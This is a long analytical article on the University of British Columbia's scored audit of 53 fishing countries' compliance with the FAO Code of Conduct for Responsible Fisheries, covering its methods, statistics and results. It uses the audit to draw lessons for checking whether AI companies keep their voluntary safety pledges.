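# Scoring compliance with voluntary codes: the UBC audit of fishing nations and its lessons for AI safety commitments

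## The FAO Code, the AI companies' pledges, and who checks them

A voluntary code is a published set of commitments that its signatories are not legally required to keep. One of the broadest is the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries, which the members of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted on 31 October 1995. It sets out how countries should manage fish stocks, control their fleets, farm fish and trade in the catch, and no body can punish a country for ignoring it. In 2008 and 2009, a team at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and its partners published scores for how well the 53 largest fishing countries followed one part of the Code.

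Since 2023 the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed several safety pledges that, like the FAO Code, are voluntary. The pledges are public, but each company holds most of the evidence about whether it keeps them. Fishing nations have been in a similar position for thirty years, and there is a fairly complete record of who checked their compliance and how.

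### Why sign something that nobody can enforce?

Governments use voluntary codes partly for speed. FAO's members adopted a treaty on high-seas fishing vessels in November 1993, but it came into force only in 2003, once enough countries had accepted it. The voluntary *Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* took four and a half years from the first call for "new concepts" of responsible fishing, in March 1991, to a unanimous vote, and it applied from that day. It covers FAO members and non-members, regional bodies, fishers, processors and traders. A binding text of that breadth would probably not have passed unanimously.

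Parts of a voluntary code can also become binding later. Under Article 1.1, the Code is voluntary, but some of its provisions are based on existing international law, and other treaties may make further provisions binding. Countries can also copy its clauses into their own statutes, and according to a UN paper, FAO takes the Code into account when it helps to draft or revise national fisheries laws. A government that signs is therefore agreeing to move toward the Code's standards at its own pace.

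Companies make pledges for their own reasons. A pledge leaves the wording largely to them, carries no fine, and lets them show customers and regulators that they take a risk seriously. It may also delay a stricter law. A government may lack the votes for a bill, or may not yet know how to regulate a fast-moving technology sensibly, and a pledge gives it something to announce within months.

The weakness comes from the same features. If signing is easy and breaking the commitment has few consequences, a signature is little evidence that the signatory will comply, and someone has to check to tell careful signatories from careless ones.

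### Three ways of checking

The cheapest check is the self-report, in which a fisheries ministry or a company describes its own compliance. It has the advantage of coming from the people who know the organization best, but the obvious defect that they are judging their own work.

In review by fellow signatories, others who have made the same promise examine each signatory's account of its compliance. The compliance committee of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose member governments manage tuna fishing in the Atlantic, works this way, although the commission's rules are binding rather than voluntary. Papers from the committee's 2026 meeting in Brussels give some indication of the work involved. ICCAT (2026) listed among its options a longer review cycle for some measures, and earlier deadlines to give members more time to read each other's submissions.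 Fellow signatories understand the subject and can ask awkward questions, but they also have a reason to be lenient because they will be reviewed themselves.

In an independent scored review, an outside team draws questions from the text of the code and answers each one for every party, using whatever evidence it can obtain. It then publishes a number or grade for each party, along with the criteria. The UBC audit was one such review. Readers can compare parties, and they can dispute a score because the reasoning is published. But the reviewers lack an insider's access, so if a party does not publish something and nobody leaks it, they have to guess or leave a gap.

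A checking scheme can combine these methods, for example by having an outsider audit a self-report. For the fisheries Code, the countries reported on their own compliance.

### What FAO may do under the Code

The UBC team scored one of the Code's twelve articles, Article 7, on fisheries management, which uses the verb "should" throughout. States should adopt measures for the long-term conservation and sustainable use of fish stocks, and base them on the best scientific evidence available. They should identify the domestic groups with a legitimate interest in a fishery and consult them. Where a stock crosses a border or lives on the high seas, the states that fish it should cooperate, if appropriate through a regional organisation.

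Under Article 4.2, FAO "will monitor" how far the Code is put into practice and how it affects fishing, and its secretariat reports the findings to the Committee on Fisheries. All states, however, only "should actively cooperate with FAO in this work". FAO must therefore monitor the Code without any right to answers from states. The article gives it no power to inspect ports or demand documents, and sets no consequences for a bad report or a failure to respond.

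The Committee that receives the reports is a meeting of governments, held every two years in Rome. It dates from 1965 and, according to FAO's *Committee on Fisheries* page, is the only global intergovernmental forum where members take up fisheries and aquaculture. Because the countries being monitored also receive the reports, the process comes close to review by fellow signatories, but the Committee mostly does not see individual countries' results. *Progress in the Implementation of the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (2004), the FAO secretariat's report for the 2005 session, gave members' answers as percentages, and a companion paper broke them down by region. A footnote in the report named twelve members whose replies had arrived too late to count.

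### Countries mark their own work

FAO's main monitoring tool is a questionnaire that it sends, usually every two years, to its members, regional fishery bodies and some non-governmental organisations. The table shows the share of members that replied. The dates are for the reports to the Committee; FAO sent out the questionnaires in the year or so before each report.

| Report | Members that answered | Share of membership |
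|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | 56% |
| 2003 | 105 | 57% |
| 2005 | 49 | 27% |
| 2007 | 70 | 37% |
| 2009 | – | 35% |
| 2011 | – | 36% |
| 2020 | 119 | about 60% |
| 2022 | 99 | 50% |
| 2024 | 136 | 69% |

The low response rate in 2005 was partly due to the reporting burden, as some members told FAO that they were struggling with the growing number of fisheries reports they owed to national and international bodies. The secretariat proposed asking only every four years, which would have made 2009 the next report. At the 2005 session, governments commended FAO on its report, called for a "decade of implementation" and voiced concern about how few of them had answered, according to FAO's *Report of the twenty-sixth session of the Committee on Fisheries* (2005). FAO's *Progress in the Implementation of the 1995 Code of Conduct* (2006), prepared for a 2007 session that the four-year plan would have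 skipped, suggested that this concern might explain the recovery to 37 percent, an increase of about twenty replies.

A change of a few percentage points between rounds probably means nothing, because the figures depend on whether late replies are counted and on how the European Union responds. Counting the twelve late replies would have raised the 2005 figure to about a third, and counting eleven late replies would have raised the 2007 figure to about 43 percent. According to a statistical note on the 2011 questionnaire (FAO 2012), the EU answers most questions on behalf of its member countries, so the European region's replies came only from the EU and three countries outside it. The EU still answered most questions for its members in 2022.

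The bigger problem is that the replies are weak evidence of conformity. Over 90 percent of respondents in the 2005 report, and over 95 percent in the 2007 report, said that their national policies and laws conformed to the Code, wholly or in part. Since only 27 percent of members had answered in 2005, that year's figure shows only that about a quarter of the membership claimed at least partial conformity, and "in part" could cover almost anything.

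Other answers in the same reports cast doubt on the claim. One in five respondents in 2005, and one in four in 2007, had no fisheries management plans at all. The answers on precaution are an even better test, because FAO asked both whether countries applied the precautionary approach and how. The approach means, roughly, fishing less when the data on a stock are poor. Almost 90 percent of respondents in 2005 said that they applied it, but the mechanisms they listed were mostly ordinary fisheries management, such as access rules, quotas, closed seasons and gear restrictions. Fewer than 5 percent named anything specifically precautionary, such as a lower catch limit where data were short. In 2007 almost every respondent claimed to apply the approach, but the secretariat concluded that countries understood it poorly and applied it little.

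A single follow-up question revealed this gap of about 85 points between the yes answers and the evidence for them. The respondents were not necessarily lying, since an official who believes that any quota is precautionary can tick the box in good faith. But a form without that question will record nearly universal compliance.

Blank answers also made the results uncertain. In 2005, 51 percent of responding countries had reliable figures for at least some of the stocks they fished if a blank counts as a "no", and 78 percent did if blanks are excluded. FAO was open about this and published both figures, but they are 27 points apart and cover only the countries that replied.

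Trends are even less reliable, because each round has a different set of respondents. FAO noted in 2005 that the share of countries with satellite-type vessel monitoring had risen from 26 percent in 2001 to 70 percent. The technology was certainly spreading, but the 2005 sample was about half the size of the earlier one, and a ministry with enough staff to fill in a long form on time probably also has enough to track its fleet. Nobody can tell from the published percentages how much of the increase came from new equipment and how much from countries without it dropping out of the sample.

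By 2022 FAO had switched to a scale, and in its *Progress in the Implementation of the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (2022), members rated their own conformity from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). The averages were 3.94 for legislation, 3.86 for policy, 3.81 for institutions and 3.65 for operations and procedures. Even by their own account, countries did slightly worse in operations and procedures than in law and policy. In the same round, 42 percent of respondents said that their main fisheries law in force dated from before 1996. Those laws may have been amended since, or may have been sound to begin with, but a reader would want to see the statutes before accepting the average for legislation, and the questionnaire results do not include them.

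### FAO's own verdict in 2012

In 2011 FAO's Office of Evaluation commissioned outside consultants, led by the Australian fisheries expert Meryl Williams, to assess the organisation's support for the Code. The team interviewed about 455 people, visited 15 countries, and reported "general dissatisfaction" with this monitoring system (FAO, 2012). The complaints concerned how often the questionnaire was sent out, how few countries answered it, and the bias that came from relying on countries' subjective accounts of themselves. The evaluators judged that response rates had been too low to permit any analysis of progress.

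The evaluators were so blunt because response rates had fallen sharply in some regions. Between the 2000 and 2010 questionnaires, Africa's rate fell from 74 to 23 percent and Asia's from 48 to 12 percent. Only four of Asia's 33 members replied in 2010, though the region has several of the world's largest fishing fleets. The Southwest Pacific's rate rose from 42 to 67 percent. An average over such a sample describes only the countries that replied.

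Opinions in the countries the team visited ranged from "This is a flagship global document" to "It needs a professional questionnaire". Some governments assembled staff from several agencies to complete the form. Others treated it as a chore, and one interviewee spoke of handing it to "a junior behind a desk". The evaluators summarised an earlier analysis for FAO by the fisheries consultant Gilles Hosch. It had found inconsistent answers and no shared understanding of basic terms such as "indicators" and "management measures", so two countries could mean different things by the same answer.

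The evaluators did see some benefit in the exercise. FAO's summary of the replies started a debate in the Committee that shaped the rest of the session and fed into decisions at higher levels of FAO. Nearly all the governments and regional bodies that answered the evaluators' survey thought the discussions worthwhile, and some wanted FAO to require stricter reporting. The survey is limited evidence of wider support, though, because only 30 percent of member countries answered it. They were largely the same ones that had answered FAO's last questionnaire, and the governments that had given up on the process did not explain why.

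The remedies proposed to the team included national workshops, help from regional bodies in completing the form, and benchmarks for measuring a country's progress. Countries would still have reported on themselves under all of these. The evaluators noted that the UBC audit, which scored countries from outside, had shortcomings of method and a narrow focus on Article 7, but they called it "reasonably objective" and accepted its finding of a huge gap in implementation. FAO's evaluators therefore placed more trust in an outside score than in the countries' self-reports to FAO.

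They also found that the Code had no theory of change, by which they meant an account of which activities were supposed to lead to which results. FAO's fisheries staff likened the Code to the Bible or the Koran, a set of principles against which to judge conduct. Compliance with such a text is hard to monitor by any method, because someone must first decide what counts as compliance.

FAO has since repaired part of the system. FAO (2022) told the Committee that it was revamping the questionnaire's web application, and two years later, according to FAO's *Progress in the implementation of the code of conduct for responsible fisheries* (2024), 136 members replied, the highest share in the table. This answers the complaint about low response but does not reduce bias, because countries still report on themselves. In January 2024, FAO's *Fisheries Management Practices* (2024) acknowledged that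 there was still no systematic global framework for assessing fisheries management. The secretariat went back to the questionnaire data to study how members managed their fisheries.

FAO's *Working documents* lists the papers for the Committee's September 2026 session. A single paper covers progress on the Code, the state of world fisheries and the UN's development indicators for the oceans. The Code is still well regarded. In August 2026, the Market Advisory Council, which advises the European Commission on seafood markets, called it "a cornerstone of global fisheries governance" in *Thirty-Seventh Session of the FAO's Committee on Fisheries* (2026). About thirty years after the Code was adopted, the council was still urging the EU to press for all FAO members to implement it.

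### The AI companies' pledges

Three AI pledges matter most for the comparison. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness about their models, and nine more joined over the following year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The third pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

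Nobody can compel signatories to keep these pledges or follow the Code. Both therefore raise the questions of who checks whether signatories comply and whether publishing the results changes what they do.

The main difference is that the signatories of the AI pledges are competing companies, not states. Fishing nations also compete, since a fleet that holds back leaves fish for its neighbour, but managing its waters carefully does not threaten a country's survival. A company that delays a product for another month of safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, and it has good reason to suspect that the rival is making the same calculation. Companies are therefore probably more tempted than states to make promises and then quietly cut back on the promised work.

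Competition also makes some checks harder to arrange. Governments in a tuna commission can read one another's reports, but AI companies treat much of what a reviewer would want to read as a trade secret, and competition law complicates detailed talks among rivals. Most checking is therefore left to the companies themselves and to outsiders. Outsiders have a harder job than they did in fisheries, where a country's laws are public and scientists publish research on the condition of its fish stocks.

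In other ways companies are the easier case. Article 5 of the Code makes allowances for developing countries that lack the means to comply, and the 2012 evaluators found that many members did lack them. The largest AI companies cannot claim the same. There are also far fewer signatories, and it is easier to see which of six companies has not answered a questionnaire than which countries make up the 31 percent of FAO members that did not.

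The seafood trade shows that companies will sometimes tolerate being checked by name. The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF) sets conservation measures for participating tuna companies and publishes their audit results. In February 2026, it updated its latest compliance report to record which gaps the companies had since closed (ISSF 2026).

No legislature can impose the Code on a fishing country that scores badly against it, but a national legislature could also turn an AI company's pledge into law over the company's objections. A published record of broken promises would be an argument for doing so.

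## How the UBC team scored 53 fishing countries

The UBC team used a method that one of its members, the fisheries scientist Tony Pitcher, had designed in 1999 while visiting FAO in Rome. In 2003, with support from the conservation organisation WWF, the team began work on the 53 countries that took about 95 percent of the world's reported marine catch. *Safe Conduct?* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues, 2008) sets out the scores, the criteria and most of the arithmetic.

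### From 46 clauses to 44 questions

The team decided against marking each country on each of Article 7's 46 clauses because the clauses vary so much in scope. Some make a single narrow point, while others "cover almost every fishery management device ever invented". Clause 7.2.2, for example, deals with oversized fleets, small-scale fishers, biodiversity, depleted stocks, pollution and lost fishing gear. A country may do well on two of these and badly on the rest, and a single mark would hide that. Many clauses also repeat each other, so scoring each one would penalise a country several times for the same failing.

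John Caddy, another fisheries scientist, had turned the Code into a checklist of 193 questions in 1996. Most needed only a yes or a no, and 108 concerned Article 7. Pitcher (1999), in *Rapfish, a rapid appraisal technique for fisheries*, cut the 108 down to 43 and included the working notes. The note on the requirement to use the best scientific evidence reads "unscoreable". The note on the requirement for a legal framework reads "who will deny this?", presumably because a question that every country answers with yes does not distinguish between them. The team later added a 44th question, drawn from Article 8, about vessels that register in another country to avoid the rules.

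The team sorted the scoring questions into six fields. Three cover intentions (what laws and plans say) and three cover implementation (what happens in practice).

| Field | Questions | Counts toward | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management objectives | 9 | Intentions | Whether plans aim to restore depleted stocks |
| Framework (data and procedures) | 7 | Intentions | Whether catch statistics are timely, complete and verified |
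| Precautionary approach | 9 | Intentions | Whether plans exist to restrict fishing in an emergency |
| Stocks, fleets and gear | 7 | Implementation | Whether excess fleet capacity is shrinking |
| Social and economic | 6 | Implementation | Whether management meets the needs of fishing communities |
| Monitoring, control and surveillance | 6 | Implementation | How well the vessel monitoring scheme works |

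The audit has 25 questions on intentions and 19 on implementation, a split that roughly follows the two halves of FAO's monitoring duty under Article 4.2. The precautionary field counts toward intentions, but one of its questions covers how much of its waters a country closes to fishing and whether anyone polices the closure. A country needs more than a statute to score well on that question. Including some practice in the intentions score probably makes intentions and implementation look closer than they are.

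Pitcher tried to keep the Code's own balance of emphasis, but merging clauses inevitably shifted it. The 44 questions come from 46 clauses, but they are not spread evenly across them. Seven have clause 7.2.2 as their main source, and five more have clause 7.6.9, on waste, unwanted catch and closed areas. No question cites some of the other clauses, including 7.7.2, under which penalties should be severe enough to work. A country with good inspectors and trivial fines would therefore lose marks only indirectly, for example on the question about how well it stops illegal fishing.

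### What the numbers from 0 to 10 stand for

The team scored each question from 0 to 10, with written criteria for some of the scores. It treated scores below 4 as a fail and scores of 7 or more as good.

One question in the precautionary field is "Are stock-specific limit reference points estimated and employed?" A limit reference point is a level of remaining fish or fishing pressure beyond which a stock may collapse. If a fishery reaches that level, managers should take drastic action, such as closing it. A country scores 0 if it has no such limits, 3.5 if its scientists have estimated them, 7 if its managers actively use them, and 10 if they are "working almost totally satisfactorily". A country that estimates its limits but ignores them therefore narrowly fails. Scorers could raise such a narrowly failing score if they found and cited other relevant evidence.

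These criteria are fairly good, because two strangers with the same documents would probably choose similar scores. Agreement would be harder on this question from the monitoring field: "On a scale of 0 to 10, how effective is the observer scheme?" Observers travel on fishing boats and record what the crew catches and throws back. A 0 means that the country has no scheme and a 10 means "almost fully effective", but there is no guidance for the scores in between, so it is unclear whether a country with observers on a tenth of all trips should get a 2 or a 5. Four of the six monitoring questions have criteria only for the two ends of the scale, and these questions concern what happens at sea, where a scorer in an office most needs guidance.

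The scorers also used finer rules than those in the published scale. For the question of whether a country has formal reference points of any kind, the scale gives 0 for no, 5 for partially and 10 for completely. Pitcher and colleagues explain elsewhere in their report that a country would normally get no more than 3 for applying a classical model to one or two fisheries, and they give Morocco as the example. A country that had done this for most of its fisheries could get up to 6, as in Brazil. Denmark's 8 and Canada's 9 required up-to-date methods across most fisheries. These distinctions are sensible, but a reader who had only the scale might well have given Morocco a 5.

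Pitcher originally wrote the questions for single fisheries and tried the method on 42 Canadian ones, and many questions still contain the words "this fishery". This wording makes national scores harder to interpret, because a 5 can mean mediocre management everywhere, or excellent management of half the fisheries and no management of the rest.

The team scored developing countries by the same standard as the others and applied the Code's allowance for them only when interpreting the results. This keeps the scores comparable, but a low score can reflect either unwillingness or poverty, and readers need the commentary to tell which.

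### Evidence, scorers and checks

The scorers started from FAO's summary of each country's fisheries and added national laws, treaties, reports to FAO, reports by non-governmental organisations, agency websites, published and unpublished research, and information from experts. Together, the country reports run to about 1,200 pages and cite about 2,500 references, an average of 47 per country. Australia's report cites 179, while the one on the United States cites 13 and Peru's cites nine, although Peru had the second-largest catch in the world. A short list may contain the best sources, but the amount of evidence behind a score did not depend on the size of the country's catch.

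One of five primary scorers drafted each country's scores. For every question, the scorer gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest scores that the evidence allowed. Two or more other members of the team then reviewed and adjusted the draft, using their own knowledge and sources. The primary scorer looked for missing information, and the team checked the result again before posting the draft on an open website for anyone to criticise. After FAO's Committee on Fisheries met in 2005, the team also asked experts in the countries for comments.

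For 33 of the 53 countries, the team also sent the score sheet for external validation to a fisheries expert in the country or familiar with it. These 33 included the ten largest fishing countries. The other 20, including South Korea, Iceland and Denmark, accounted for about 15 percent of the world catch. The project produced 2,332 scores, 44 for each country, and took nearly three years. The team corrected scores as new information arrived, then froze them in April 2008 for the final analysis.

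This is more checking than most rankings get, but the checkers were less independent than the number of steps suggests. *Evaluations of compliance with the FAO (UN) Code of Conduct* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and Pramod, 2006), the volume of country reports, lists Pitcher as an author of every report except Brazil's, or 52 of the 53. Having one person work on almost every report helps keep the marking consistent, which matters in a comparison. It also means that if Pitcher read a criterion too strictly, the internal reviews were unlikely to catch it.

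External validation had similar limits. Some validators worked for the fisheries agency of the country being scored, so they knew the facts but had an interest in the score. Others had ties to the team. The 2008 report lists Daniel Pauly, Rashid Sumaila and Trevor Hutton among its validators, and all three had helped to develop the scoring method at UBC. It also lists several people who wrote the China report, but they may have checked someone else's work, since the list does not match names to countries. The individual score sheets name the validators, except those who asked for anonymity, so a reader could check who validated which country.

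Posting the assessments publicly was perhaps the most valuable check. A ministry that thought its score unfair could read the reasoning and references behind it and send a correction. The team had updated its assessments of twelve countries by the time the final report came out.

### When nobody knows how much illegal fishing there is

One scoring question concerns how many vessels fish illegally. Its scale runs backwards, from 0 for none to 10 for almost as many illegal vessels as legal ones, or more. The software later reverses the scores. The criteria end with the instruction "If no information is available, score 10," so a country with no information on illegal fishing gets the worst possible mark. This rule was already in Pitcher's 1999 draft.

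Neither document explains the rule, but a good argument supports it. Information on illegal fishing exists mostly because governments have sent out patrols, counted offenders and published the results. If scorers left blanks out or gave them a neutral 5, a country with a bad problem could improve its score by no longer looking for illegal fishing. FAO had the same difficulty with blank answers to its questionnaire and published its figures both ways. The UBC team chose one treatment, announced it in advance, and put the burden of proof on the country.

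However, the rule treats missing information as evidence of noncompliance. A poor country with few patrol boats and few poachers gets the same mark as one with many poachers. The team could instead have recorded the widest possible score range, from 0 to 10, to show its uncertainty. That would have reflected what the team knew more honestly, but it would also have put the average simulated score near the middle of the scale, so countries would again have benefited from withholding information.

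The rule applies to only one of the 44 questions. For the others, scorers had to infer what they could and presumably showed their doubt by widening the range. A few questions have default scores for cases where they do not apply. A country without Indigenous peoples gets 5 on the question about their rights, while fishing gear that cannot be lost gets 10 on the question about lost gear. *Using questionnaires based on the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (Caddy, 2007) reports that a team scoring Hawaii's longline tuna and swordfish fisheries against the Code was stricter, giving a zero on any question where compliance was uncertain. The choice between these rules would affect the results much more for AI companies, because outsiders lack evidence on far more of the questions.

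### How Rapfish turns scores into a percentage

The team used Rapfish rather than simply averaging each country's scores. Researchers at UBC had been developing this method since 1996 to compare fisheries. Rapfish draws a map on which countries with similar scores lie close together, then measures each country's position between an imaginary worst case and an imaginary best one. Kavanagh and Pitcher (2004) supplied the software in *Implementing Microsoft Excel Software for Rapfish*.

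The software first standardises the scores. For each question, it subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A result of +1 then means one standard deviation above the average, whatever the question. In 1999 this was necessary because some questions were scored from 0 to 2 and others from 0 to 5. By the time of the audit, all questions were scored from 0 to 10, and standardising mainly changed how much each question counted.

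Next the software measures how different each pair of countries is by squaring the gap between their scores on each question and adding up the squares. If two countries differ by 1 on three questions and by 3 on a fourth, their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, and three quarters of it comes from the one large gap. Pitcher chose squared distances after comparing five variants of the method on made-up fisheries, because a fishery's position moved most steadily with squared distances as its scores improved.

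The software then uses multidimensional scaling to turn the table of distances into a map. Someone who knew only the distances between European cities could draw a fair map of the continent in much the same way, by moving dots around until the distances fitted. Because each field has nine questions, no flat map can fit every distance exactly, so the software searches for the one with the least distortion.

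Such a map places similar countries near each other but doesn't rank them. To rank them, the team added two imaginary countries as anchors, one with the best possible score on every question and one with the worst. The software rotates the map until the line between the anchors is horizontal, then marks the worst as 0 percent and the best as 100. A real country's score is its horizontal position along that line. Its height on the map reflects its mix of strengths and weaknesses, and the team did not use height in the rankings.

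Two anchors were not enough to keep the map the right way up. In early tests, a trivial change in the data could flip it upside down. This happened in about a quarter of the trials when Pitcher dropped one question at a time from a set of Canadian data. Adding two more imaginary cases, each with top scores on half the questions and bottom scores on the other half, mostly fixed the problem. By 2008 the team was using a ring of these imaginary cases.

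Maps of this kind also need enough cases, and Pitcher adopted a rule of thumb of three for every question. The largest fields have nine questions and so need 27 countries, well below the 53 that the team scored. A single map of all 44 questions would need 132 countries, which is a good reason to treat the six fields separately. The 2008 report is unclear about how the team calculated the overall scores. In one place it describes them as the combined results of six separate maps, and in another as the result of mapping all 44 scores. If the second description is right, the team broke its own rule when it produced the overall ranking.

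### From a scorer's doubts to an error bar

The software repeats the mapping 200 times. In each run, it draws a new random score for every question from a triangular distribution between the scorer's lowest and highest scores. The probability peaks at the scorer's best estimate and falls in a straight line to zero at either end.

In an invented example, a country's lowest score on a question is 3, its best estimate is 5 and its highest score is 6. The triangle has a base from 3 to 6, a peak at 5 and a total area of 1. The area to the left of any score x below the peak is (x − 3)² ÷ 6, which reaches a quarter at about 4.2. Above the peak, the area to the right of x is (6 − x)² ÷ 3, which is a quarter at about 5.1. These two values are the quartiles, so half of all the draws fall between them. The average draw is about 4.7, below the scorer's best estimate of 5, because the range extends further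 below that estimate than above it.

For each country, the team drew error bars at the quartiles of the country's 200 positions on the map. It preferred quartiles to the usual standard errors because the results were often lopsided, as in the example. That is reasonable, but the report calls the bars "confidence limits", and many readers will assume that they cover 95 percent of the positions, when they cover only half. In the invented example, a 95 percent range would run from about 3.4 to 5.7, more than twice the width of the bar. Two countries whose bars do not quite touch may still be in the wrong order.

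Another reason to think the bars are too narrow is that the software apparently drew each score independently, as the description implies, while real scoring errors often point the same way. If nine questions all had the range in the example, independent high and low draws would largely cancel out, and the middle half of the nine-question average would run only from about 4.5 to 4.8. But a scorer who takes a ministry's website at face value will be too generous on all nine questions, and averaging won't remove that error. The simulated runs reflect only the scorers' own doubts, so they can't reveal a bias the scorers did not notice.

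### What the two statistical tests covered

The team tested its maps for leverage and stress. To measure leverage, it removed one question at a time, redrew the map and calculated how far the countries moved. It considered anything above 10 percent undue influence, and no question exceeded 6 percent. Stress measures how badly a flat map distorts the true distances. Values below 0.25 are acceptable by a common convention, and all the maps were below that threshold, although the report does not give the individual values.

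On this basis the team called the maps statistically valid. But a leverage of 6 percent is not negligible. In Pitcher's earlier work on the ethics of Canadian fisheries, the most influential of nine questions had a leverage of about 6.5 percent, which Pitcher took to mean that removing it could shift a fishery's score by about 13 points. A shift of that size would change many ranks in the middle of a table of 53 countries. Both tests also concern only the map, so they would not reveal that a scorer had misread a law.

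### Would a plain average have done as well?

A simple total of the scores would probably have worked as well for ranking countries, because the position on the horizontal line behaved much like a total in tests on imaginary fisheries. Pitcher started with all zeros on ten questions and raised one answer by one point at a time until every answer had full marks. The percentage rose steadily with the total, although the steps were somewhat larger near the two ends than in the middle. In another imaginary fishery, the answers changed a great deal while the total stayed about the same, and the percentage hardly moved.

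The two methods give different results when some questions spread the countries out more than others. If the map kept ordinary distances perfectly, a country's position on the line would equal a weighted average of its scores, with each question weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Questions on which countries differ least would then count most. Suppose a field has two questions, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and a country scores 8 on the first and 3 on the second. Its plain average is 5.5, but its weighted average is (8 × 1 + 3 × ¼) ÷ 1¼, or 7.0. The real method squares the distances and flattens the map, and the anchors' extreme scores may even out the spreads, so the actual effect was probably smaller. Still, nobody seems to have chosen to give more weight to questions with similar answers. The weighting follows from standardising the scores, and few readers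 of the rankings would have suspected it.

Rapfish's map adds a vertical dimension, which separates countries that reach the same score for different reasons. Two countries can both score 45 percent, one with good laws and no patrols and the other the reverse. This distinction is useful to researchers, but it doesn't appear in the rankings, and readers can learn much the same from the six field scores. The treatment of uncertainty doesn't require a map either, since the same 200 random draws could be used with an average.

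The Hawaiian team used a simpler method. It scored each question 0, 0.5 or 1, added up the scores for each article of the Code, and divided by the maximum possible. The result is easy to check by hand, but the scale is cruder, since a country that has barely started and one that has nearly finished both get 0.5.

Caddy's more basic objection to Rapfish was that it suits the Code only if someone first merges the clauses, which involves value judgements on which users will differ. The anchors also seemed subjective to him. The objection to anchors has little force against the UBC audit, where the imaginary best country simply gets top marks on everything and the judgement lies in the criteria. The objection to merging clauses is harder to answer. Caddy wanted users to be able to trace each answer to a clause that governments had negotiated, and the UBC team partly met this aim by printing clause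 numbers beside every question. But his own checklist has a similar problem, because a clause split into five questions counts five times as much as a clause that yields one, and Caddy left users to decide whether to correct for that.

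## What the UBC scores showed and how far they can be trusted

None of the 53 countries reached the 70 percent needed for a good score. The highest score, apparently Norway's, was about 60 percent. Only five other countries (the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia) had error bars that reached 60, according to Pitcher and colleagues. Twenty-eight countries failed, with scores below 40. They included five of the ten largest fishing nations: Peru, Russia, Indonesia, India and Thailand. The lowest score was 9.

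Some press coverage left out these differences. Global Issues' *Plenty of Blame for Collapsing Fish Stocks* (2009) reported that every government with a fishing fleet had failed to manage its fisheries responsibly, although 28 of the 53 countries in the audit received failing scores.

Excess fleet capacity, meaning more boats than the fish can support, was one of the weakest subjects. Pitcher and colleagues wrote that over 90 percent of countries were failing to tackle it, and only the United States, New Zealand, Iceland and Japan clearly did well. But the 90 percent figure includes countries whose error bars touched the fail line as well as those that failed, 48 in all, so the number of clear failures is probably lower. The team sometimes counted borderline countries in both the passing and failing groups. On reference points, the stock levels and fishing rates that managers steer by, it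 reported 25 countries with acceptable scores and 31 with unsatisfactory ones, a total of 56, although the audit covered only 53 countries.

The worst average on any question was 1.6 out of 10, for preventing lost nets and traps from continuing to catch fish, and 29 countries scored zero on it. The best results were on vessels that register abroad to avoid the rules, where 40 countries came within range of a good score. Evidence was thin on both subjects, which probably lowered the scores on lost gear and raised those on foreign registration. A country that never wrote about lost nets appeared to do nothing about them. On foreign registration, the scorers relied heavily on one report that named offenders, so an offending country missing from that report would have appeared compliant.

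### Practice scored below law, but not by much

On average, countries scored 8 points lower on implementation than on intentions. Nineteen failed on intentions and 28 on implementation.

| Field | Counts toward | Countries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Management objectives | Intentions | 16 |
| Framework (data and procedures) | Intentions | 13 |
| Precautionary approach | Intentions | 26 |
| Stocks, fleets and gear | Implementation | 43 |
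| Social and economic | Implementation | 23 |
| Monitoring, control and surveillance | Implementation | 15 |

Much of the gap seems to come from stocks, fleets and gear, the field that covers surplus boats, unwanted catch and lost nets. Monitoring also counts as implementation, but fewer countries failed on monitoring than on objectives or precaution.

Comparing fields that cover different subjects gives only a rough measure of the gap between law and practice. The gap was about twice as wide where the team asked about both for the same subject. Countries averaged 17 points lower for shrinking their fleets than for measuring them and planning to shrink them, and 16 points lower for reducing the waste and damage from fishing gear than for having rules about it. Even these figures need some interpretation. Myanmar scored higher on shrinking its fleet than on planning to, apparently because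 the fleet had declined through neglect.

FAO's evaluators later accepted the audit's finding of a huge gap in implementation. They presumably meant the gap between what countries did and what the Code asked of them, which was larger than the 8-point difference.

### Namibia outscored the European Union

Developed countries scored higher on average, at 46 percent compared with 26 percent for developing countries. But the ranges overlapped a great deal, from 29 to 60 percent among developed countries and from 9 to 56 percent among developing ones.

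Namibia failed only four of the 44 questions. It was one of four countries with a good score for monitoring, and only Namibia and Norway came close to 60 on implementation. Malaysia failed 19 questions but ranked as high overall as many European countries.

European Union countries scored poorly given their means. In Science Media Centre's *experts comment on a report in Nature*, which collects reactions to the commentary presenting the team's results, the fisheries biologist Doug Herdson noted that the United Kingdom came 14th, below Namibia and South Africa. He was more surprised that EU countries ranged from 10th to 31st when all were supposed to follow one Common Fisheries Policy.

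Part of that spread has a fairly simple explanation. The EU sets the objectives centrally, but national governments enforce them and run their own inshore fisheries. Poland and Latvia, the only EU members that failed overall, had also joined in 2004, in the middle of the period that most of the data came from, and had hardly had time to apply the common policy. But length of membership does not explain the results on discards, the fish that crews throw back dead, where every EU country in the audit failed, including the founding members. Pitcher and colleagues thought the EU's rules on waste were "well-crafted" and widely ignored.

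### Compliance with the Code, or good government in general?

The scores closely tracked the overall quality of government. Pitcher and colleagues compared them with the World Bank's governance index, which combines ratings of factors such as the rule of law and control of corruption, and found a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Squaring 0.86 gives 0.74, so the governance index alone could predict about three quarters of the variation in the scores. The correlation was 0.84 with Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, 0.69 with the UN's Human Development Index and 0.65 with Yale's Environmental Performance Index. Income inequality and the size of the catch showed no significant relationship with the scores.

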